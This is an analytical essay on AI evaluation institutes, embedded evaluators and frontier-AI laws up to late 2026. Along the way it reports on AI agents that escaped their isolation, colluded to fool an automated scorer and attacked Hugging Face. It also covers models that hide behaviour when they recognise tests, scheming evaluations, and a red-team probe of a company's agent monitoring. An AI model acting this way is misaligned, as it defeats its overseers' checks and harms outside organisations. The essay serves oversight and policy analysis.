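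A law could have covered models that companies do sell in Britain, but developers who feared that a bad result would shut them out of a market might have shared only what the law required. UK AISI's best results depend on developers switching off safeguards and explaining how their systems work. Voluntary access was therefore close to the only useful option Britain had in 2023, and possibly better than a law for learning about models quickly.

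The United States had more choice, because the leading developers are American companies. Congress could have given the institute a right to test models, a director with a fixed term and a duty to publish. It is doubtful that Congress would have passed such a law, and the disagreement between Habryka and Karnofsky about the politics of 2023 applies here too. But a right of access would not have prevented the main loss in 2026, because the American institute could still see the models. It needed protection from the officials above it. The founders could have recognised that need in 2023 without knowing anything about future AI, since governments interfere with inconvenient agencies in every field.

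Cooperation between institutes is a partial remedy. UK AISI helped launch what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have tested agents together and met in Seoul in July 2026 to agree on good practice. Britain has separate agreements with Germany and Australia. These arrangements spread testing skills to more countries and make it harder for one government to destroy those skills, but they don't give anyone access to a model that its developer refuses to share.

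Institutes that lost all access could still test *open-weight* models, which anyone can download. In the summer of 2026, UK AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. These institutes would therefore learn what the best models could do roughly half a year late, as long as developers kept releasing strong open ones. That would be too late to influence a release, but it could be early enough to warn hospitals and banks before most criminals had the same tools.

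A shared record of findings would best show how valuable this access is. For every fault an institute reported, the developer could state when it received the report, whether its own staff already knew, what it changed, and whether it made the change before release. An independent auditor could check the details that had to stay secret. If the institutes mostly found faults that companies had missed, losing access would make models noticeably less safe. If companies nearly always knew already, the institutes would be valuable mainly for informing governments and the public, and the American decision to stop publishing would have removed most of that value.

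The models that UK AISI missed could provide another test. If it eventually receives Mythos 5.1, it could run the tests it would have run before release. Any serious faults that Anthropic had not found or fixed by then would show what earlier access could have caught. The American institute could do the equivalent by publishing its 2026 assessments after a delay, so that outsiders could compare them with what the companies had said about the same models at the time.

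## Whether outside evaluators were testing the right thing

METR and Apollo Research began by doing much the same job as the government institutes, but without government backing. Between 2022 and 2024, developers would give a small outside team a few days or weeks of online access to a nearly finished model. The team looked for dangerous abilities and reported what it found, but had no power to delay the release.

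METR gave models practical tasks, mostly in software, and recorded which ones they could finish without help. Apollo Research looked for *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues an aim that its developer does not share. A tester might give a model a goal, let it discover that its developers want something else, and watch whether it deceives them. In April 2026, Apollo tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for deception, scheming and sabotage. It used a checkpoint (a saved version of a model) much like the final one and compared the results with those from earlier checkpoints and older models.

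### What the early format produced

METR is famous mainly for one graph, as Wiblin notes in *Landmark new METR report*. The graph plots each model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it, and the model may be much faster or slower.

To measure it, METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results:

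chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* describes how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. If *b* is 1 and the horizon is four hours, the model should succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave GPT-4 a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet one hour and Claude Opus 4.5 more than five hours. A correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that it could not reliably measure longer horizons with its current tasks.

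METR has too few tasks that long, and they are expensive to add because each one takes skilled people days of paid work. Shorter tasks do not help much. If *b* is 1, a model with a 20-hour horizon should pass 71% of eight-hour tasks, and a model with a 40-hour horizon should pass 83%. On a dozen such tasks, METR would expect about nine successes from the first model and ten from the second, and chance could easily hide that difference.

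Other people now depend on METR's time-horizon measure. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead) estimates that time horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months, and Anthropic and UK AISI have published similar figures. METR's early start helped because measuring the trend requires comparable results from old models, which companies eventually withdraw.

METR could have produced most of its time-horizon graph without seeing any model before release, because ordinary customer access is enough to run the tasks. The graph is therefore a good argument for founding METR early but a weak one for pre-deployment testing. It also measures only ability, so a long horizon doesn't show whether a model will follow its instructions, or whether its developer would notice if it didn't.

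### Danger before release

METR itself pointed out the limits of pre-deployment testing in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025. A company may use a powerful model internally before releasing it, and during that time the model could sabotage research, copy its weights to outside computers, or persuade people to help it. A test shortly before release comes too late to prevent this. Laboratories that study dangerous pathogens have to take precautions long before anyone uses the results, and METR wanted similar rules for developers of powerful AI.

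Evaluators had already asked for more than a brief look at a finished model. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) announced a paper its researchers helped write, which argues that auditors need to look inside a model as well as at its answers. In an early account of its methods, AISI suggested testing throughout a model's life, for example whenever a model in training beat the previous best on general benchmarks.

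Evaluators knew they needed deeper access a year before any developer treated a model as dangerous, and METR had described the risk from internal use four months before that point. Evaluators probably kept to the old format because developers decided what they could see. Someone founding METR in 2025 would have known about the problem from the start, but would still have needed the developers' permission to address it.

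In late September 2026, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* argued that testing final checkpoints could not have caught that summer's incidents, because the incidents arose much earlier in development. It added that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. For instance, testing the model alone cannot reveal that the company monitors only some of its agents.

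### Models that recognise tests

Apollo's other objection was that models increasingly notice when they are being tested. They may then hide what they can do or behave better than they otherwise would, according to O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, reported signs of this awareness in 1–2% of cases with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% with some experimental models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a rise from 2% to over 20% during part of the training of OpenAI's o3. Apollo later found that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate it had yet seen.

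Hobbhahn also described experiments in which researchers changed how aware a model was that it was being tested. The model did more covert harm when they lowered its awareness and less when they raised it. This is better evidence than the rising percentages, because it suggests that recognising a test changes what a model does.

An invented example shows how much this could distort a result. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it thinks a situation is real and 1% of the time when it recognises a test. If it recognises a fifth of the tests, testers will measure a rate of 8.2%, close to the true 10%. If it recognises nine-tenths of them, they will measure 1.9%. Tests would still be informative at the recognition rates Hobbhahn reported, but the true rates may be higher, because the models may not have written down every suspicion. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a model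 that can both deceive people and recognise tests could appear harmless to testers and act differently once in use.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several models by launching tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. A flaw in the benchmark made some agents' tasks impossible, and many of these agents looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and worked together on ways to fool the automated scorer. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

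OpenAI invited in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published in August, they concluded that the agents were trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined in, though one refused.

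The incident supports Apollo's case for deeper access more clearly than its point about timing, because outsiders had already tested at least one of the models in the experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the usual way. METR had published a time horizon for it in June, and Apollo's own assessment found no evidence that it posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models Apollo compared it with. Apollo's finding may have been correct, since it was only a comparison.

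The outside evaluators had not tested hundreds of agents working together inside OpenAI's own systems. A test of one agent alone in a sandbox could miss this behaviour at any stage of development. Testing earlier checkpoints would help only if the evaluators also recreated the conditions in which OpenAI used its models.

The agents also knew they were in a test, but this didn't make them behave better. They attacked another company because they were so focused on their score. Evaluators therefore have to worry about both models that behave well to please a tester and models that break rules to get a higher score.

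### Who could have investigated

The investigators first arrived on 29 July, nine days after OpenAI realised that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI had planned for two days on site but invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data, which gave them six days in all. They worked from the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and thought. This was far too much to read, so Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

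According to Charnock and colleagues, the outside evaluators could not question the main model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. OpenAI also excluded earlier incidents in training, a later break-in to its own infrastructure, and its planned repairs from the inquiry. The inquiry gave a good account of what the agents did, but did not establish which part of their training had made them act that way. METR later said a full investigation could take weeks or months, The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such an investigation would have to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's repairs dealt with the cause.

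Three people on site for six days can do at most 18 days of work. OpenAI could have found three capable researchers at a university or a security company, but it would have had more trouble finding people who already knew how to study AI agents, whom it trusted enough to admit within days, and whose conclusions outsiders would believe. METR had spent three weeks doing similar work inside Anthropic that March. It also had a standing policy of not taking payment for such assessments, so nobody had to decide during an emergency whether OpenAI should pay its own investigators.

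The obvious alternatives had problems. The American government institute had been ordered not to publish its assessments, and UK AISI had discovered its own accident the day before the first visit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has described the supply of outside assessors as "relatively nascent".

Without METR, the same three people might still have worked on AI safety, and OpenAI could have hired them individually. But the inquiry would probably have started later, and people would have had less reason to trust it. This is one of the clearer cases in which an organization founded years earlier made safety work more valuable, although OpenAI's restrictions left the work much less valuable than it could have been.

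According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers doubt that better security controls alone can prevent similar incidents. If they are right, companies will need people who can explain why agents misbehave as well as people who can contain them.

### When the test itself caused the harm

Outside evaluators caused some of that summer's accidents. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills for their developers, set up an exercise that was supposed to be cut off from the internet but was not. The models attacked what they had been told were practice targets.

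Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its models had reached real organisations' systems, according to SC Media. Two of those organisations had not noticed until Anthropic told them. In an OpenAI test, an invented target happened to share its name with a real website, and the model treated the site as part of the exercise and broke into it. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces these disclosures to a single faulty scenario, which Irregular says it fixed before the first disclosure on 30 July. OpenAI says two outside partners also reported models going beyond the limits of a test, so Irregular was not the only evaluator with problems.

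Three runs in 141,000 is about one in 47,000, so checking a small sample would almost certainly have missed them. The same fault affected more than one developer because they used the same supplier. If a few evaluators serve the whole industry, they gain experience quickly, but their mistakes also spread quickly across developers.

Like UK AISI's accident, these accidents weaken the argument that evaluators can safely learn how to test models by practicing on early ones, because habits that were harmless with weak models can become dangerous as models get stronger. They don't show that outside testing was a mistake, since OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment OpenAI had built itself.

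The commentary in SC Media recommends that testers keep a dated record of the exact set-up for every run, and that they be required to warn all affected customers when they find a fault, even if they found it during someone else's test. Evaluators could have adopted both rules in 2023, because neither requires knowing how capable models would become.

### Embedded evaluators

METR had started working inside companies before the summer's incidents. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. Wiblin describes the task as imagining being an evil Claude and working out how to run inside the company without permission.

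The tester found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. One left some agents' activity largely unmonitored, and METR thought nobody was likely to find it without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Anthropic fixed another within 24 hours, so the outside test led to a repair. Testing a finished model would not have revealed either weakness, because both were in the company's monitoring.

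On 12 September Amodei promised to give embedded evaluators lasting access to Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same kind of employee-like access. Nine days later GovAI, a research group that studies AI policy, published the paper by Charnock and colleagues. They identify seven things that a developer and its evaluators have to settle:

- what the evaluators examine;
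- how they gather evidence;
- how long they stay;
- when assessments take place;
- what terms govern the work;
- what the public learns;
- who hears about serious problems.

They recommend starting with three subjects: how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models remain aligned throughout training and use. Evaluators should be able to test systems, interview staff and read internal records, because each source is a check on the others. For example, a document may describe a monitoring system as working perfectly, while the engineer who runs it knows that people often ignore its alerts.

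Charnock and colleagues want this work to be continuous because companies change their models and tools so often that findings from a scheduled visit are soon out of date. A company that knows when inspectors are coming can also prepare for them. American regulators keep at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant for similar reasons. The main drawback is that evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may become reluctant to criticise them. Rotating the evaluators and having colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings would both help.

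Under these recommendations, evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months. They would take findings first to a named senior employee responsible for safety, then serious or unresolved problems to the board or another oversight body. If the company still failed to act, they should eventually be able to go to the government. Charnock and colleagues admit that this last step will be hard to arrange while the system is voluntary.

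Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares the recommendations with the leading arrangement at Anthropic and one of the four at OpenAI.

| | GovAI's recommendation | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
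| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators | Enough to cover the subjects examined | Six | Six |
| Length | Continuous | Ongoing, as Amodei promised | Four months |
| Systems and records | The same access as internal risk staff | Broadly comparable to internal risk teams | Those needed for agreed claims about agreed models |
| Conversations with staff | Interviews and internal messages | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
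| Publication | Detailed reports at least quarterly | No prior approval, limited redactions | Two reports, with redactions of confidential material |

Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them, as its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can choose what to look for within agreed limits. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect problems such as deception. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will analyse what happens inside models during training. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings.

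Critics thought this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee without approval contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can talk substantively. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no set standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but agreed that OpenAI had not given them employee-level access.

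The restriction on conversations with employees is the most damaging. Employees often know which safeguards their colleagues skip, and one with bad news may not want the company to hear about the conversation first. But even OpenAI's narrower programme gives outsiders training records and intermediate checkpoints that earlier testers rarely saw.

Anthropic's arrangement is closer to what both companies promised, though it is small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*) that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. He thinks they will struggle to read everything while also designing their own tests, and he thinks Anthropic should add evaluators as its models improve.

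The early results from Anthropic are promising. METR's October estimate of how much AI was speeding up the company's research depended on internal data that no test of a finished model could have supplied. But the assessment was heavily redacted, which shows that even evaluators with good access can be unable to tell outsiders what they saw.

### Who pays and who may publish

METR took no money from OpenAI for the Hugging Face inquiry but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a basic description of the inquiry's scope and terms. The private version contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, apart from removals they noted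 in the report.

The evaluators also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They admitted that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. Refusing payment therefore removes only part of the conflict of interest, because an evaluator that takes no money still needs the company's permission for its next investigation.

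One reader, commenting on a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent inquiry. The reader wanted AI investigators to have, by law if necessary, the same access and editorial freedom as the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes.

Companies that sell tests depend on developers more directly. Irregular waited to publish its account until its customers had commented publicly, which was courteous to them but delayed the information for everyone else. In January 2026, Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and it now offers a monitoring tool. If AI developers became major customers for that tool, Apollo would have a reason to avoid upsetting them.

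Anthropic has three levels of evaluator with different rights, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Those at the lowest level, including the biosecurity group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval. Only METR is at the highest level. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, privileged information and some details of model design among the things Anthropic can redact. METR can tell readers what kind of information is missing and whether it thinks the redaction was justified.

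Apollo has weaker rights at OpenAI. OpenAI cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, but it can remove the confidential evidence behind it. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. That right is useful, but readers learn very little if they are told only that OpenAI declined to confirm an unspecified statement.

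Legal risk gives companies another reason to limit what evaluators write down. Charnock and colleagues mention that a court once ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control, citing the Hugging Face incident as one of 80. OpenAI's lawyers may now see a frank internal assessment as future evidence against the company. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance how to handle demands for such documents, but a contract cannot override a court order.

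### What would settle it

An experiment could separate the effects of earlier and deeper access. A developer would choose a serious fault that its staff had found but not announced. One outside team would get only the nearly finished model, as in 2023. Another would get the same model in a copy of the company's working environment, with many agents running at once. A third would also see earlier checkpoints and training records. If only the third team found the fault, Apollo would be right that testing has to start earlier. If the second team also found it, the main weakness of the old format would be that it tested models outside the setting where companies use them. One fault would prove little, so several developers would need to repeat the experiment.

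Developers could also plant known flaws in their monitoring and count how many the embedded evaluators find. This would test Krell's claim that six people are too few. Without planted flaws, nobody can tell whether a clean report means the company is safe or that the evaluators ran out of time.

Staff records from METR and Apollo would help show whether the evaluators had to exist beforehand. The two groups could publish when each member of their embedded teams joined and where that person learned to do the work. If most had spent years testing earlier models, the founders of 2022 and 2023 deserve much of the credit for the inquiries of 2026. If most joined in 2026 from universities and security companies and were soon just as effective, a group founded much later could have done the same work, provided a developer let it in.

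## Whether early designs can be corrected, compared with building later

A mistake in an early rule does little harm if someone corrects it before a dangerous model arrives. Faults in the first versions therefore show that the institutions of 2022 to 2024 came too early only if those faults were hard to fix, or if institutions built later would have suited the danger better and still been ready in time.

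Laws are usually the hardest rules to revise. Williams and Freund write that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU, and Illinois followed in July 2026.

### How much of the early design became law

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies mainly to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), each company must write, publish and follow a framework describing how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally.

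SB 53 does not set thresholds or specify which safeguards should follow. A company chooses both and can change them whenever it likes, provided it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days. So the thresholds that people guessed at in 2023 did not become fixed in law. If the RSP had been Anthropic's framework under SB 53 in February 2026, the company could still have dropped its promise to pause, then published its reasons up to 30 days later.

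The law did lock in the format, since it is written for companies that define thresholds and base their safeguards on them. A company that found a better way to manage risk would still have to publish a framework of this kind. That burden looks small so far, as Williams and Freund consider Anthropic's newer Risk Reports broadly consistent with the quarterly risk summaries that California expects.

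A larger problem is that California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it breaches its own framework, but not for writing a weak one. Each fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company in this group, but even a small fine gives companies a reason to promise less. Habryka predicted this in 2023, and Anthropic's separate, weaker compliance framework fits his prediction. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because it left developers flexibility in how they implement their safety measures.

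### The parts that are harder to change

SB 53 makes some definitions harder to change. A state department must review every year whether the law still covers the right models and companies, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. The review does not include the definition of a "critical safety incident", which may need review more.

A developer must report such an incident within 15 days. Two of the four kinds of incident require a death or an injury. The third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the law sets a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face caused no known deaths or injuries, so probably only the fourth kind could have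 required OpenAI to report it, and lawyers could argue over whether the attack qualified.

Illinois signed its law, which used much the same definition, two weeks before OpenAI discovered the attack. Lawmakers had therefore written both definitions before they could learn from the clearest example of what they were trying to define. Writing early did limit what they could foresee, though the problem concerns one clause.

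California left a way to improve the reporting rules without another vote. Its emergency office can designate a federal standard that is about as strict or stricter, and a developer can then follow that standard instead. California was also right to require, almost ten months before the attack, that frameworks cover the danger of a model getting around oversight inside the company.

New York shows that legislators can revise a law quickly, though not always to make it stricter. The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, nine months before it takes effect (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendment replaced much of the text with language from California's law (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). It also cut the maximum fines by 90%, so a first violation can now cost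 a company up to $1 million and a later one up to $3 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

The final act gives rulemaking authority to a new office in New York's financial regulator, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026). This authority may matter more than the fines, because officials who can write rules may be able to fix details in months without waiting for lawmakers.

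### Audits before there were auditors

Illinois's SB 315 copies most of California's law but adds a yearly independent audit from January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit's conditions. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to do so on the developer's premises and without copying them. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the report.

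The audit checks compliance with the law's section on frameworks, according to DLA Piper (2026). An auditor could therefore report that a company had kept every commitment in a framework that was too weak. But the auditor also has to assess whether the people responsible for safety have real authority, and a company cannot meet that requirement by writing a vaguer framework.

Opponents said the audit requirement in an Illinois AI bill came too soon. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that one critic in committee saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from becoming an auditor. Legislators amended the bill to clarify who could perform audits and to move the deadline from 2027 to 2028. Anthropic was among those who had suggested amendments. A representative of TechNet, a technology industry group, still objected that private auditors would make highly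 subjective judgements without national standards or certification.

The objection has some merit. Latham & Watkins expect few candidates to qualify at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and safety researchers may never have done a formal audit. Anthropic has cited the lack of established reviewers as one reason its own reports don't get more outside review. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create such reviewers by committing to hire them.

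The Illinois deadline does something similar for the whole industry. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates sought audits in the two earlier laws but failed to get them, and that the delay leaves about a year and a half to train people. That is close to the 20 months Anthropic had between its first RSP and ASL-3.

Illinois thus filled a gap in California's design about nine months after California finished it. A federal challenge or an act of Congress could undo the correction. The law firm Wilson Sonsini thinks the audit rule may leave Illinois more exposed to a federal challenge than the other states. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses OpenAI's proposal that Congress adopt the state laws nationally and then bar states from adding their own. A national rule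 would be simpler to follow, but the next correction of this kind would have to go through Congress.

### Europe's test of acceptable risk

The EU's AI Act is binding, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives developers one way to comply with its rules on the most capable general-purpose models. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the Act with California and New York laws as rules that generally require developers to assess and disclose how they manage risk. On that view, only Illinois has moved on to verification.

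Besides disclosure, a developer that signs the Code agrees to set criteria for acceptable risk, judge each model against them, and go ahead only if the model passes. Under SB 53, a company could publish an alarming assessment and release the model anyway, as long as its framework allowed this. If it had signed the Code, doing so would break a commitment it had made to a regulator.

This is part of what the risk-management critic asked for in 2023. The critic also wanted an independent body to make the estimates, but the developer writes its own criteria and does the first assessment. How much the test adds will depend on whether European officials are willing to reject weak criteria.

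| Rule | Applies from | Limit on acceptable risk | Outside check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice | August 2025 | The developer sets one and must stay within it | European regulators |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | None required | No audit, but the developer must describe its use of outside assessors |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | None required | No audit, but a state office can write further rules |
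| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, frameworks and audits from 2028 | None required | Yearly independent audit |

None of the four laws specifies which capability is too dangerous to release. A company that finds a threshold in the wrong place can move it, so companies have not been stuck with early guesses about biology or hacking. The weakness of the laws is that they also let a company move a threshold that was in the right place.

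### Guidance written after the July incident

The best example of a late design is American guidance for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. NIST (the standards agency that includes CAISI), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published its ten voluntary practices on 16 October 2026, 88 days after OpenAI discovered that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

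The agencies define a *control incident* as one in which agents compromise the limits their operator set by taking significant actions that nobody instructed them to take. National Law Review explains that the AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas in an ordinary cyberattack a computer system is the target. The definition does not require an injury, and the agencies also define near misses. The agencies' definition fits the Hugging Face attack much better than California's does.

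The practices also match what went wrong that summer. UK AISI's accident happened because its agents had an open internet connection. Under the practices, operators should send any internet traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only approved destinations, and should expect agents to find mistakes in the set-up. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should also place "canaries", which raise an alarm when an agent gets somewhere it shouldn't be, and start a training run only if senior leaders accept the risk.

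After an incident, operators should pause similar agents, keep the evidence, and replay the incident to check that the new controls would have caught it. If it occurred during training, the repair should neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect. OpenAI's experiments had already shown that penalising a model's written reasoning can make misbehaviour harder to detect.

Eighty-eight days is fast for three agencies, but they had started earlier. In July 2025 the White House had directed NIST, in its AI Action Plan, to add AI to existing plans for handling incidents. Raunak and Cihon presented that task at a NIST workshop on 14 May, two months before the attack (*AI Incident Management*, 2026). More than 400 people took part, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. At the same workshop, Nelson said that NIST's guidance on ordinary computer incidents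 goes back to 1991 (*800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

Security agencies from five countries had published advice on using AI agents safely by 1 May, so it is doubtful that the October document was, as National Law Review says, the first government effort to help designers reduce the risks of agents. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) lists the agents' own behaviour among the risks the advice covered.

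The October practices also draw on CAISI's experience of testing frontier models and their safeguards, according to ExecutiveGov. The best late design therefore relied partly on an institute founded in 2023. Without the institute, NIST could still have adapted its advice on protecting networks and keeping logs, but it would probably have had less to say about agents that attack their own monitors.

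### Who the new guidance leaves out

NIST wrote its guidance on rogue AI agents knowing about the incidents, but still missed things. The guidance is mainly for organisations that are training or testing agents. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 incidents that four AI companies disclosed between July and October. About half reached an outside party, and none of those outsiders was training or testing an agent at the time.

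He gives examples of how slowly the victims found out. OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. Many organisations keep their logs for 90 days. Under that policy, Australia would have had six days left to examine its logs from the breach, and the three companies' logs would already have been deleted.

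His company sells security services, so he has a reason to find gaps that customers need to fill. Under the guidance, operators should notify anyone whose systems their agents compromise, and share timelines and transcripts. But the guidance does not cover what a hospital or a ministry should do when the notice arrives. NIST plans further work on agents, so it could fill this gap fairly soon.

A voluntary document can become hard to change too. National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and it expects the new definitions to appear in contracts and insurance forms. NIST could revise its definition in a few months, but contracts that quote the old one might run for years.

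### A fast accord and late adopters

Politicians moved faster than the agencies. On 29 September, 71 days after OpenAI's discovery, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to police themselves. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court.

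Very little of this depended on a summer of break-ins. METR had already asked for accountability to outsiders in 2023, and Illinois had made audits compulsory in July. The audits will also need auditors, and the people with the most relevant experience work at bodies such as METR and Apollo Research, which both date from 2023 or earlier.

Companies that adopted scaling policies late had the advantage of being able to study more capable models first. But Williams and Freund write that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. A company that copied the RSP in 2025 could have copied its faults too, including requirements that Anthropic abandoned the next year.

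Late adopters haven't had better outcomes either. The Future of Life Institute gave Meta and xAI low grades, which may reflect less concern about safety rather than timing. Still, the grades suggest that starting later doesn't by itself produce a well-fitting design, since someone has to use the extra information.

Copying can also improve the older policies. Since version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and the cost is comparable. If Anthropic keeps that promise, it could use a later company's better idea to improve an early policy without a full rewrite.

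### Early against late, with invented numbers

The earlier model gave a well-fitting institution a multiplier of 5 and a badly fitting one 0.5. It can be extended to compare an early body with a late one. Suppose there are six generations of AI models and only the last two are dangerous. The founders of the early body have a 0.5 chance of a good fit, and those of the late body, who have seen much more, have a 0.9 chance. The expected multipliers are:

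early: 5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.75

late: 5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 4.55

The early body scores 5.5 over the two dangerous generations, compared with 9.1 for the late body. Practising on four generations of harmless models doesn't raise the early body's score unless it learns from them. The early body catches up if its staff redesign it to fit as well as the late one before the fifth generation arrives.

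People may not finish the late body in time. The table adds that possibility, and a generation with no institution counts as 1.

| Case | Fifth generation | Sixth generation | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No institution | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Early, never redesigned | 2.75 | 2.75 | 5.5 |
| Late, one generation behind | 1 | 4.55 | 5.55 |
| Early, redesigned after the fifth generation | 2.75 | 4.55 | 7.3 |
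| Late, ready in time | 4.55 | 4.55 | 9.1 |
| Early, redesigned in time | 4.55 | 4.55 | 9.1 |

A late body that misses one dangerous generation does only slightly better than an early body that never improves. Let *p* be the chance that people redesign the early body in time, and *q* the chance that they finish the late one in time. If an early body that misses its chance never changes, the expected totals are:

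early: 5.5 + 3.6*p*

late: 5.55 + 3.55*q*

These formulas are almost the same. With these numbers, starting early is better whenever *p* is slightly larger than *q*, so the choice depends on whether fixing an existing institution or building a new one is easier to do in time. The founding date matters only because it affects *p* and *q*.

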